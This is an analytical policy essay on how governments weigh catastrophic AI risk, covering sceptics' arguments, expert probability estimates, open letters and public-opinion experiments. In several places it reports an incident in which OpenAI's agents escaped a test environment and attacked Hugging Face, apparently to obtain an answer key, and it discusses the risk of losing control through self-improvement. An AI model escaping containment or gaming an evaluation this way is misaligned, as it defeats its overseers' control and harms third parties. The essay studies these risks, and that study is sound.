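The programme saves an expected £1 billion a year, ten times what it costs. But it raises the chance of a four-year term without a catastrophe by less than one percentage point, so it changes the outcome in about one term out of 128. In each of the other 127, the government has spent £400 million and has no benefit to point to. Even with the programme in place, a catastrophe happens in about 3.2% of terms, while the programme prevents one in about 0.8%. A prime minister who funds it is therefore four times as likely to preside over a catastrophe, and have to justify the spending afterwards, as to avert one.

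So far the example assumes that the whole loss would fall on Britain. If the £500 billion were the world's loss and Britain's share of it were 4%, Britain would save an expected £40 million a year and spend £100 million. A government that counted only its own citizens would reject the programme, although it would still return £10 to the world for every £1 spent. Countries could solve this by sharing the cost, if they could agree on the shares. Delay would weaken the case for the programme less. If the benefits began only after 20 years, discounting at 3.5% a year, the British Treasury's standard rate, would cut their value by about half, and the programme in the original example would still be worth about five times its cost.

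The example includes a known reduction in risk, which AI policy lacks. Healy and Malhotra could measure the damage that flood defences had prevented, but nobody knows whether testing frontier models lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by a fifth, by a thousandth or not at all. Sceptics can reasonably raise this objection.

Government budgets do not closely follow the logic of free-riding either. Britain outspends the United States on testing, although it could reasonably have left the work to the United States, which has the most direct means of reducing the risk because most of the leading developers are American. Britain may spend more because a government will pay for a global benefit when it also expects prestige or investment from it.

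Pandemic preparedness before 2020 is a useful comparison because it largely lacked some of these pressures. Britain could stockpile masks without letting a rival power pull ahead, its government employed many people who understood infectious disease, and pandemics had happened before. British officials ranked an influenza pandemic among the gravest risks to the country, and in 2016 they rehearsed for one in Exercise Cygnus, which found that existing plans could not cope with a severe outbreak. The government had still not carried out many of the exercise's recommendations when COVID-19 arrived, partly because it had moved officials to preparing for a no-deal Brexit. Crowded agendas and the fact that voters rarely reward prevention may therefore be enough to stall a government, even on a danger it has acknowledged and rehearsed for.

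## Could paying little attention be the right judgement?

A government that fails to prepare for pandemics or floods has clearly made a mistake, because both recur. It is harder to say the same about AI, because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. Anyone who accuses a government of inattention to AI risk assumes that the risk deserves more attention than it gets, and some well-informed people think it doesn't.

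### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) made the most influential case for calm in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, and rejected the view of it as something like a separate species that might become superintelligent. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, divided the process into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn the models into products, early users learn what the products are good for, and finally whole industries reorganise around them. The last stage is the slow one, as it was with electricity. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and changed nothing else, which worked badly. It took about 40 years to discover that electricity allowed a different layout,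 built around the assembly line, with new ways of training and hiring workers.

In an earlier essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when developers build it. They concluded that governments have many places to intervene and can worry less about how fast the models improve. In medicine, one of their examples, a majority of American doctors use AI, but for some that means transcribing dictated notes. The share who ask a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation also restrain careless use.

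They don't think recursive self-improvement would remove these limits, because the limits lie outside the AI system. A new drug needs clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients, even if a very clever system designed it. They also believe people can control AI without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals, and that such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

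This argument does not justify government inaction. Narayanan and Kapoor think the unpredictability of AI's effects makes the challenge for institutions more serious, and they want governments to build resilience, the ability to absorb unexpected harm and adapt to it. The argument also does not excuse neglect of the harms AI already does. As a review on the legal site Jotwell points out, it does not extend to laws on matters such as deepfakes and misinformation.

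The argument is stronger for harms that require millions of users, such as mass unemployment, than for harms that require only one. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen does not have to wait for hospitals to reorganise, and no professional code restrains him. He would still have to obtain materials and do laboratory work, and a government can make both harder, whereas a hacker faces far fewer physical obstacles.

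Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. A government that relies on their argument therefore has to keep watching how close the companies are to achieving it. In *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, a critic suggested that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and admitted to wanting this too. Even if that explains the essay's popularity, it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

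### Waiting for better evidence

A government that regulates a technology before understanding it may restrict the wrong thing, and a bad rule can be hard to remove once companies and officials have organised their work around it. Some AI rules, for example, apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Lawmakers like this threshold because computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to danger, since a small model may be more dangerous than a huge one.

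Sceptics also ask what AI adds to dangers that already exist. If a poisoner can find a recipe with a search engine, restricting the chatbot that would give the same recipe achieves little. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand this marginal risk. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors took a milder position in a 2024 article, asking for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily.

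Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence makes the evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of it and publish what suits them. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth, and those successes helped engineers to discount warnings.

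Industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation before. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They also found that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors, including Meta's vice-president for AI research, had ties to AI businesses that the article did not disclose. It should have disclosed them, but those ties do not weaken the argument for good evidence.

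The more useful part of the reply distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can justify delaying a ban, but argue that it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 process measures, including a register of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute to study AI.

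The two camps disagree less on this point than it seems. By 2025, leading advocates of evidence-based policy also wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about safety, and protect outside researchers. California has taken roughly this approach. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He said that AI policy had to rest on empirical evidence. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure.

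They have not settled what to do if the decisive evidence might arrive too late. In the scientific report that followed the Bletchley summit, Bengio and his co-authors called this the "evidence dilemma", because early action may be useless or unnecessary, but waiting may leave society exposed. Casper and colleagues consider the burden of some extra paperwork "practically negligible" beside the risks, but do not estimate it. Even so, a lack of evidence is a much weaker excuse for not asking what a model can do than for not banning it. The technology newsletter Platformer noted that American law did not require OpenAI to publish the detail it gave about the attack on Hugging Face.

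### Whose interests the warnings serve

Companies can gain from alarming descriptions of their own products. Calling a model too dangerous to release also makes it sound worth paying for, and a large company can afford to follow safety rules that would ruin a small competitor. The technology historian Lee Vinsel uses the word "criti-hype" for what happens when critics accept an industry's grandest claims and so help to advertise them. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, applied the term to the Hugging Face attack, which became a kind of product demonstration for OpenAI, though the company had not staged it.

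Everyday language can exaggerate too. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (The Korea Times, 2026), a columnist objected to reports that OpenAI's agents had broken in because they "wanted" an answer key. The columnist compared the agents to a virus, whose behaviour can also be made to sound purposeful. The comparison is fair, but a virus can kill people without wanting anything, so it offers little reassurance.

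A company's motive is a good reason to check its claims, but it can't show that they are false. Some warnings have also come from people outside AI companies, including Norbert Wiener in 1949 and Bengio, a university professor. People can also profit from playing the risk down. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Nvidia responded to the July attack by launching an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations. The newsletter judged it to be mostly a lobbying effort, meant to present open-source models as safety tools while the government was under pressure to restrict them.

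What a company gives up is more informative. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both organisations that study AI risk, spend six days investigating its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face. The researchers published a 91-page report. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, noted that Anthropic had temporarily paused some of its training. A company in a race would have to value publicity very highly to give up time for it.

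Officials should be most suspicious of rules that AI companies write for themselves, as some Republican leaders have invited them to do. There is less reason to fear that large companies want rules to drive out small ones when the main duties fall only on developers of large models, as in California's SB 53.

### Present harms and distant ones

Another complaint is that talk of extinction diverts attention from harms AI is already causing, such as the spread of misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this idea in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects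 on society, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them much more.

The experiments measured how members of the public felt after reading headlines. A parliament is in a different position because its committees have limited time, and hours spent on superintelligence can't be spent on deepfakes. But there is little sign so far that catastrophic risk has taken over the agenda. African governments and American local officials, for instance, have mostly been concerned with more immediate harms. Some measures also address both kinds of risk, such as a duty to report incidents, which is useful whether a model has leaked medical records or helped someone build a weapon.

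A government might still reasonably deal with harms it is sure of before uncertain ones, even if the uncertain ones could be far larger. To make that choice well, it needs some idea of how likely the uncertain harms are.

### What experts estimate

The largest recent attempt to find out is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. The researchers invited people from their own database and asked them to nominate colleagues, recruited others through professional networks, and accepted volunteers. Of the 826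 people whose invitations they could track, 163 took part.

Each expert considered only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies take no new measures against AI risk, and again assuming that both make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives the average probability of the worst level, "catastrophic", for five of the risks.

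| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI systems pursuing the wrong goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic measures, all 24 still had at least a 5% chance.

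These numbers are startling partly because the study defined a catastrophe as anything that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or some equally grave harm to things like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina did roughly $100 billion of damage without threatening civilisation. An expert could therefore assign a high probability to a catastrophe without expecting anything close to human extinction. The 24 figures also can't be added together, because one disaster might count under several headings.

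Saeri and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and each judged the dangers they had chosen to specialise in. Four-fifths of respondents came from Europe or North America. Specialists also often give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions do.

Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, using a definition of catastrophe that requires around 800 million deaths instead of one million. Saeri and colleagues report tournament estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for such a catastrophe by 2030. They also cite a median estimate of roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century, made by AI specialists in a tournament whose results the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. The median among the tournament's "superforecasters",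 people with an excellent forecasting record on other questions, was about 0.4%.

Even the lower figure would not obviously justify ignoring the risk. A 0.4% chance of losing eight billion people means an expected 32 million deaths, before counting anyone not yet born. But the probability is a guess, and this kind of arithmetic can make almost any imagined disaster look urgent if it has enough victims. In a 2024 book that Casper and colleagues quote, Narayanan and Kapoor dismissed such estimates as meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them. They may be right, but a government that accepts their objection can't be confident that the risk is small, any more than its critics can be confident that it is large.

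### What the disagreement is about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares optimistic and pessimistic arguments about AI risk made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview series. The researchers used several language models to extract the guests' reasoning from 493 episodes released between 2018 and March 2026, break each argument into premises, and sort the premises into current facts, forecasts, definitions, values and causal claims. They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises on which each pair first diverged.

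Claims about causes made up 40% of these root disagreements and forecasts another 26%, far more than their share of the premises. Claims about current facts made up nearly 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements, and values accounted for 11%. For example, Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

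The arguments came from podcast guests rather than a sample of experts, and language models sorted them, though two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments and found no invented content. Narayanan and Kapoor would also dispute the finding about facts, since they think the two camps disagree even about how quickly people are adopting AI today. Both accounts could be true, because a debate about extinction may depend on different facts from a debate about the economy.

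Forecasts can at least be checked against what happens. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, predicted what AI would be like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about society were mostly wrong, and he has conceded the errors. His record supports the worried camp's view that models improve quickly, but also the sceptics' view that society takes much longer to change in response.

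### Sceptical claims after 2026

An incident in 2026 weakened the claim that AI does harm only when people deploy it. OpenAI was still evaluating its agents when they broke out of a controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face. Sceptics can reply that the failure was in the safeguards around the agents, and that Narayanan and Kapoor say control should come from such safeguards. But a leading developer could not contain its own models in a test, so control now looks harder than Narayanan and Kapoor suggested. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, treated the attack as exposing a huge blind spot in AI policy in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*.

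The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for failures that are almost inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. The term makes the attack sound less uncanny but hardly less serious, since Perrow developed the idea after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

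The claim that recursive self-improvement is remote has weakened too. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to it. In June 2026 Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged, and warned that full self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control. The figure is the company's own, and writing code is only part of research. A month later Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that people should take the possibility seriously, though he was not very worried about it. He said the term could cover anything from a system that automatically tests small changes to itself to one that replaces all the world's AI researchers. He expects the nearer-term kind to help mainly where success is easy to check, such as in making a model faster.

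The sceptics' account of the economy has held up better. Narayanan reported that the accuracy of leading AI agents had risen steeply over about two years, while their reliability, which includes succeeding every time and failing safely, had improved by only five or ten percentage points. The journalist Derek Thompson, who gave both sides of the argument in May 2026, noted that employment and wages for radiologists were still rising. He also quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that AI could not yet do all of any job that existed in 2022. Unreliability would not stop a hacker, who can tolerate many failed attempts, but this evidence does count against predictions that AI will soon run the economy unaided.

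No one has shown that a system can defeat a determined effort by governments and companies to shut it down. An optimist like LeCun could cite the Hugging Face attack as an example of failures happening while they are still small enough to learn from. Yampolskiy could answer that learning from failures works only until the first one that nobody can undo. The attack does not settle their disagreement, which is about what more capable systems will do.

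### How to tell a considered judgement from neglect

A government may reasonably side with the sceptics on a question this uncertain. If it has considered the question, it should be able to produce a written assessment of the dangers it examined, the evidence it used and the forecasts its conclusion depends on. A British minister told the House of Lords in January 2026 roughly that experts disagree. That is true, but it is not a reason to give the risk a low priority rather than a high one. Mike Johnson may be right that the industry's fears are overstated, but others can't check his reasoning from a remark to reporters.

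An institution that judges AI risk to need little attention should also say in advance what would change that judgement. Governments already use rules in budgeting and disaster policy under which a measured event triggers an agreed response. Such rules suit AI well because people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. A government persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor could start from their predictions that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. It could add conditions about self-improvement or agents escaping from tests, and decide which conditions would trigger compulsory inspections or a limit on release.

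Somebody then has to watch for those conditions and report on a fixed date. This need not cost much. A small country could assign two or three officials to read what AISI and other testers publish, leaving money for other needs such as hospitals. A large country that hosts frontier developers would need its own access to their models. Some of the work may have to stay secret, but the government should publish enough for outsiders to check its reasoning.

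The assessment and the conditions are of little use if nobody acts on them. Britain held a pandemic rehearsal in 2016 but did not act on many of its lessons. Somebody needs the authority and money to respond when a condition is met.

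## What have experts' open letters achieved?

Experts who want governments to take AI risk more seriously have often begun with an open letter, which takes little effort to sign and gives officials and journalists something short to quote. The main letters and statements since 2015, and one paper that set out a programme for governments, contain quite different requests.

| Letter or paper | Request | Of whom | By when |
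|---|---|---|---|
| Research-priorities letter, January 2015 | Research on keeping AI safe and beneficial | AI researchers | No date |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | AI companies or, failing them, governments | At once, for at least six months |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction | Nobody in particular | No date |
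| *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, May 2024 | A third of AI research budgets for safety, and stronger regulators | Companies, public funders and governments | No date |
| Call for red lines, September 2025 | An international agreement on what AI must never do | Governments | End of 2026 |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Nobody in particular | No date |
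| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | International work on ways to slow AI development | The US government | No date |

### The letters of 2015 and 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, published the 2015 letter. More than 150 people signed at the start, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, the businessman Elon Musk, the founders of DeepMind and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. The drafters also wrote about AI's potential to eradicate disease and poverty, so that optimists could sign too. Oren Etzioni, an optimist who signed, thought the press was giving the field a bad name.

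Bart Selman, a signer from Cornell University, said the letter's purpose was to get AI researchers to pay more attention to safety. Within days, Musk gave FLI $10 million for safety research, and by the summer the institute had awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. Musk already sat on its advisory board, so he might well have given the money without a letter. The signers did not ask governments to do anything.

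In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published a far more demanding letter. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures, including those of Bengio, Russell, Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. According to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*, some of the supposed early signers denied any involvement.

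No leading company announced a pause. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. The British government published a white paper on AI just as the letter appeared, and ITPro quoted its promise to avoid "heavy-handed legislation".

Some politicians were more receptive. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act replied with their own letter. They found parts of the pause letter alarmist but accepted its core message, asked for a world summit on AI, and promised rules for very powerful systems. The Act, passed the following year, contains such rules. In June, Britain appointed one of the signers, the investor Ian Hogarth, to lead the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute.

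By then the Center for AI Safety had published its one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. The AI researcher David Krueger had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree on it than on a letter. Rishi Sunak shared it online and wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully". In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out to the European Parliament. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public should assess such risks, reports that the question of extinction had also reached the White House and Downing Street before the Bletchley summit that November. So within six months, leaders had gone from being aware of catastrophic risk to putting it on their agendas.

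### Three requests to governments, 2024 and 2025

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* appeared in *Science* in May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened. Its 25 authors included Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They wanted companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They asked governments for regulators with expert staff and the power to act quickly, and for policies that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities. They also wanted governments to be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems.

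At Seoul, 16 companies promised to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This resembles the paper's idea of agreeing on responses in advance. The paper was published too late to shape the text much, but a draft had been online since October 2023, and other researchers and some of the companies were already promoting similar ideas. The paper's request for money has had less effect, since no leading company has reported spending a third of its research budget on safety, and the American testing centre's budget has not grown.

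In September 2025 Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the call for red lines at the United Nations General Assembly. More than 200 politicians and scientists had signed it, including ten Nobel laureates and the former presidents of Colombia and Ireland. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI to ban everywhere, and to set up a body to enforce the agreement. They suggested candidates, such as AI systems that copy themselves without human control, but left the choice to governments. Days later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". With a few weeks of 2026 left, governments do not appear close to such an agreement.

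A month after Ressa's speech, FLI published a call for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signers and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and public figures from the political left and right. Researchers have since drafted an international agreement that would implement such a ban, possibly for decades, but no government has adopted one.

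### The insiders' statement of 2026

"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, came from employees of the companies that build frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. A first-day copy of the list, in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter of them anonymous. By early August the total was 1,324, according to the programmer Willison (2026).

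The signers feared that automated AI research might speed up progress until nobody could understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing all frontier AI development, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause itself.

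OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, in the newsletter thezvi, quotes the company as writing that at some point "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement", and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

The leading sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the frontier companies to coordinate the pace of development, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September. They thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But the employees had already asked government for help because their companies could not trust one another to slow down.

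Two days later Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the July signers, wrote that he expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). Amodei published an essay on pacing the same month, and more than 20 researchers published a paper on a possible intelligence explosion, or runaway recursive self-improvement. The magazine Exame reported that, in some of the paper's tentative extrapolations, AI would by mid-2028 automate research projects that take months. With so many warnings in a few weeks, nobody could trace a later decision to that paper alone. Trump's voluntary pact with the companies also dates from September, but it was domestic, and the July signers had asked for an international effort.

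### Which letters are easiest to refuse

A prime minister could welcome the Statement on AI Risk without spending money or offending any company, because it made no specific request. The pause letter made a specific request of companies, and they refused it. Such a request can be useful even when it is refused. Altman had to explain what he thought was wrong with a pause, and Bill Gates, who did not sign, objected that asking one group to stop would not solve the problem. The July 2026 statement addresses Gates's objection by calling for a way to slow everyone at once. Deadlines are also useful, because at the end of this year anyone can check whether governments have agreed on red lines.

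Specific letters also make it harder for their supporters to agree. *Why They're Worried* (2023), which draws on a survey of the earliest signers of the pause letter, found that even these experts did not agree with every line of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI catastrophe, thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt. Vague wording makes such disagreements less visible but does not resolve them. The Decoder, a technology news site, observed that the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" did not agree with one another either, so they may well split when someone proposes a particular method of slowing down.

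Insiders have an advantage on questions of fact, because an official can tell a philosopher that he doesn't understand the technology but can't credibly say that to OpenAI's chief scientist. Insiders also have some power to do what they recommend, as Amodei does at Anthropic. But people can suspect them of serving their employers' interests, and they are unlikely to demand something that would close their own companies. Outsiders were freer to ask for a ban on superintelligence, though they had no power to impose one.

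Because the statement was a single sentence, pollsters could also put it to voters and von der Leyen could include it in a speech. But a minister persuaded by it still has to decide what to do, and the *Science* paper is more useful for that because it describes the regulator, the budget and the triggers for action. In Kingdon's terms, the statement helped people recognise a problem and the paper added to the available policies, but neither could create the political will to pass a law.

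### Cause and coincidence

Britain's response in 2023 looks like the best evidence that open letters influenced a government, but the order of events complicates it. The government announced £100 million for its AI taskforce on 24 April. Sunak discussed threats to humanity's existence with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. The Statement on AI Risk came out on 30 May, and Sunak announced the Bletchley summit about a week later. The statement cannot have caused the spending or the meeting, and officials would normally have started planning a summit before it appeared. The pause letter came early enough to affect the spending, the meeting and the summit, but so did the release of GPT-4, which impressed ministers who had never heard of the Future of Life Institute, the letter's publisher.

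"Pacing the Frontier" raises the same difficulty. It appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that he later said the world might have to pace AI development. The attack could have moved the signers and the lawmakers separately, which would make the letter appear to have persuaded people who had already changed their minds. The American government had also been restricting new models for two months before the letter, for example by forcing OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

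Organisers make the effect of their letters harder to judge by timing them to coincide with major political meetings. They published the *Science* paper on the eve of the Seoul summit and the red-lines call during the UN General Assembly, when officials were most likely to be discussing AI anyway. The timing is sensible, but it means that government action will often follow a letter even if the letter has no effect.

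Comparing countries gives a little evidence of the letters' effect. Every government could read the Statement on AI Risk, but Britain and the United States founded testing institutes within months and most others did not. The letter alone can't explain that difference, though it might have had an effect only where politicians were already interested or where the country had AI companies worth testing.

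Direct references to a letter are better evidence of its influence. The twelve European lawmakers named the pause letter and said which parts they accepted, so it clearly affected what they wrote, though not necessarily how they voted. But the Parliament had been discussing rules for general-purpose AI before the letter appeared. In 2023, the letters seem to have made it more respectable for politicians to speak about extinction, and they probably sped up plans that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already prompted.

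Public worry about AI changed little that spring, according to two surveys. On 14 April 2023, the think tank Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, reported that only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war. In early June, days after the Statement on AI Risk, the same two researchers polled 2,407 adults for *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (2023). Respondents agreed with the statement by 59% to 26%, but 68% said they worried about AI's harms only a little or not at all in daily life, barely down from 71% in April. A randomly chosen June respondent had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent, where 50% would mean no change.

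The local American officials whom Hatz and colleagues surveyed became more supportive of regulating AI. But ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter and, for some respondents, the Statement on AI Risk all came out between the two surveys, so nobody can say how much of the change any of them caused.

### Experiments on expert warnings

An experiment can avoid these problems by giving a warning to some people and not others. Two polls about the pause letter come closest to testing the effect of a list of signers. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they would support one. Of those polled, 69% were in favour and 13% were against.

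YouGov then tested three versions of the question on separate groups to check whether mentioning the leaders had swayed people. Support was 58% among those who read only a plain question about a six-month pause, 61% among those who read about the leaders and their fears, and 60% among those who also read an argument against the pause. Mentioning more than a thousand experts seems to have added about three percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance. Support had been eight points higher in the earlier poll, which used the same wording about the experts, so the sample or the few days between polls made more difference than mentioning the experts did.

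In their April poll, Elsey and Moss replaced "more than 1,000" leaders with "some" and added that other technology leaders disagreed. Support was 51%, with 25% opposed. Open disagreement among experts may weaken a warning, but this was a separate survey with different respondents, so it cannot show that the wording caused the drop in support.

Longer warnings have had larger effects. For her master's dissertation at Oxford, a student who posted her results on the Effective Altruism Forum as Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups read a frightening, hopeful or mixed article about catastrophic AI risk, and the fourth was a control. Participants then rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high).

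The frightening article raised the share who answered 7 from 2% to 9%, and cut the share who answered 1 to a third of that in the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause the most. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful one, but the differences between the three were too small to be sure of. Readers of the hopeful article were more inclined to think regulation would work, which is a reason to include a remedy with a warning, as the *Science* paper did and the Statement on AI Risk did not. The student advised caution about her results because she had tested many things without firm hypotheses. Only one article represented each tone, so something else about the text might also explain its effect.

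*Paper Summary: The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* describes a smaller project in which researchers showed articles and videos about AI risk to ten groups of 50 people. Depending on the group, between 26% and 64% of people then raised their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction. The researchers counted any increase, however small, so these figures don't measure how much the estimates rose. The much larger experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are stronger evidence that warnings of catastrophe can make people more worried about it.

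Worry does not necessarily lead to political support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the least mobilising theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. Focus groups in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) suggested how to make warnings of catastrophe more persuasive. The firm had planned to start with people's present concerns about AI and move on to catastrophe, but found that participants needed a real case of harm before catastrophe seemed plausible to them. The attack on Hugging Face provided one. It also prompted them to mention *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, possibly because the script they heard had itself mentioned Hollywood. Focus groups are too small to measure an effect, but these results are consistent with the suspicion that the attack did more than the letter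 that followed it.

People who choose to attend a talk on AI risk are a poor test of whether it persuades, because they may already be worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at Harvard put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5% on average before the event. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2%.

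All of these experiments and message tests involved members of the public, and none seems to have tested whether an expert letter changes what legislators or civil servants believe or do. Unlike survey respondents, officials have advisers, lobbyists and party loyalties to consider, and they may hear about a letter mainly through news coverage. Campaigners could test the effect on legislators fairly cheaply by sending a new letter, with its list of signers, to a random half of the more than 7,000 state legislators in the United States and comparing the two halves' questions, speeches and bills over the next year.

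## How have calls to treat AI as an emergency been received?

In the autumn of 2026 several scientists and politicians began to call AI an emergency. Some people who use the word only want a respected institution to publicly acknowledge that a danger is urgent. Others want a legislature to meet during a recess, or a government to use legal powers it does not normally have. Some of these requests are much more drastic than others. An institution can acknowledge a danger in a press release, but emergency powers can override people's property rights.

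### What a US national emergency is

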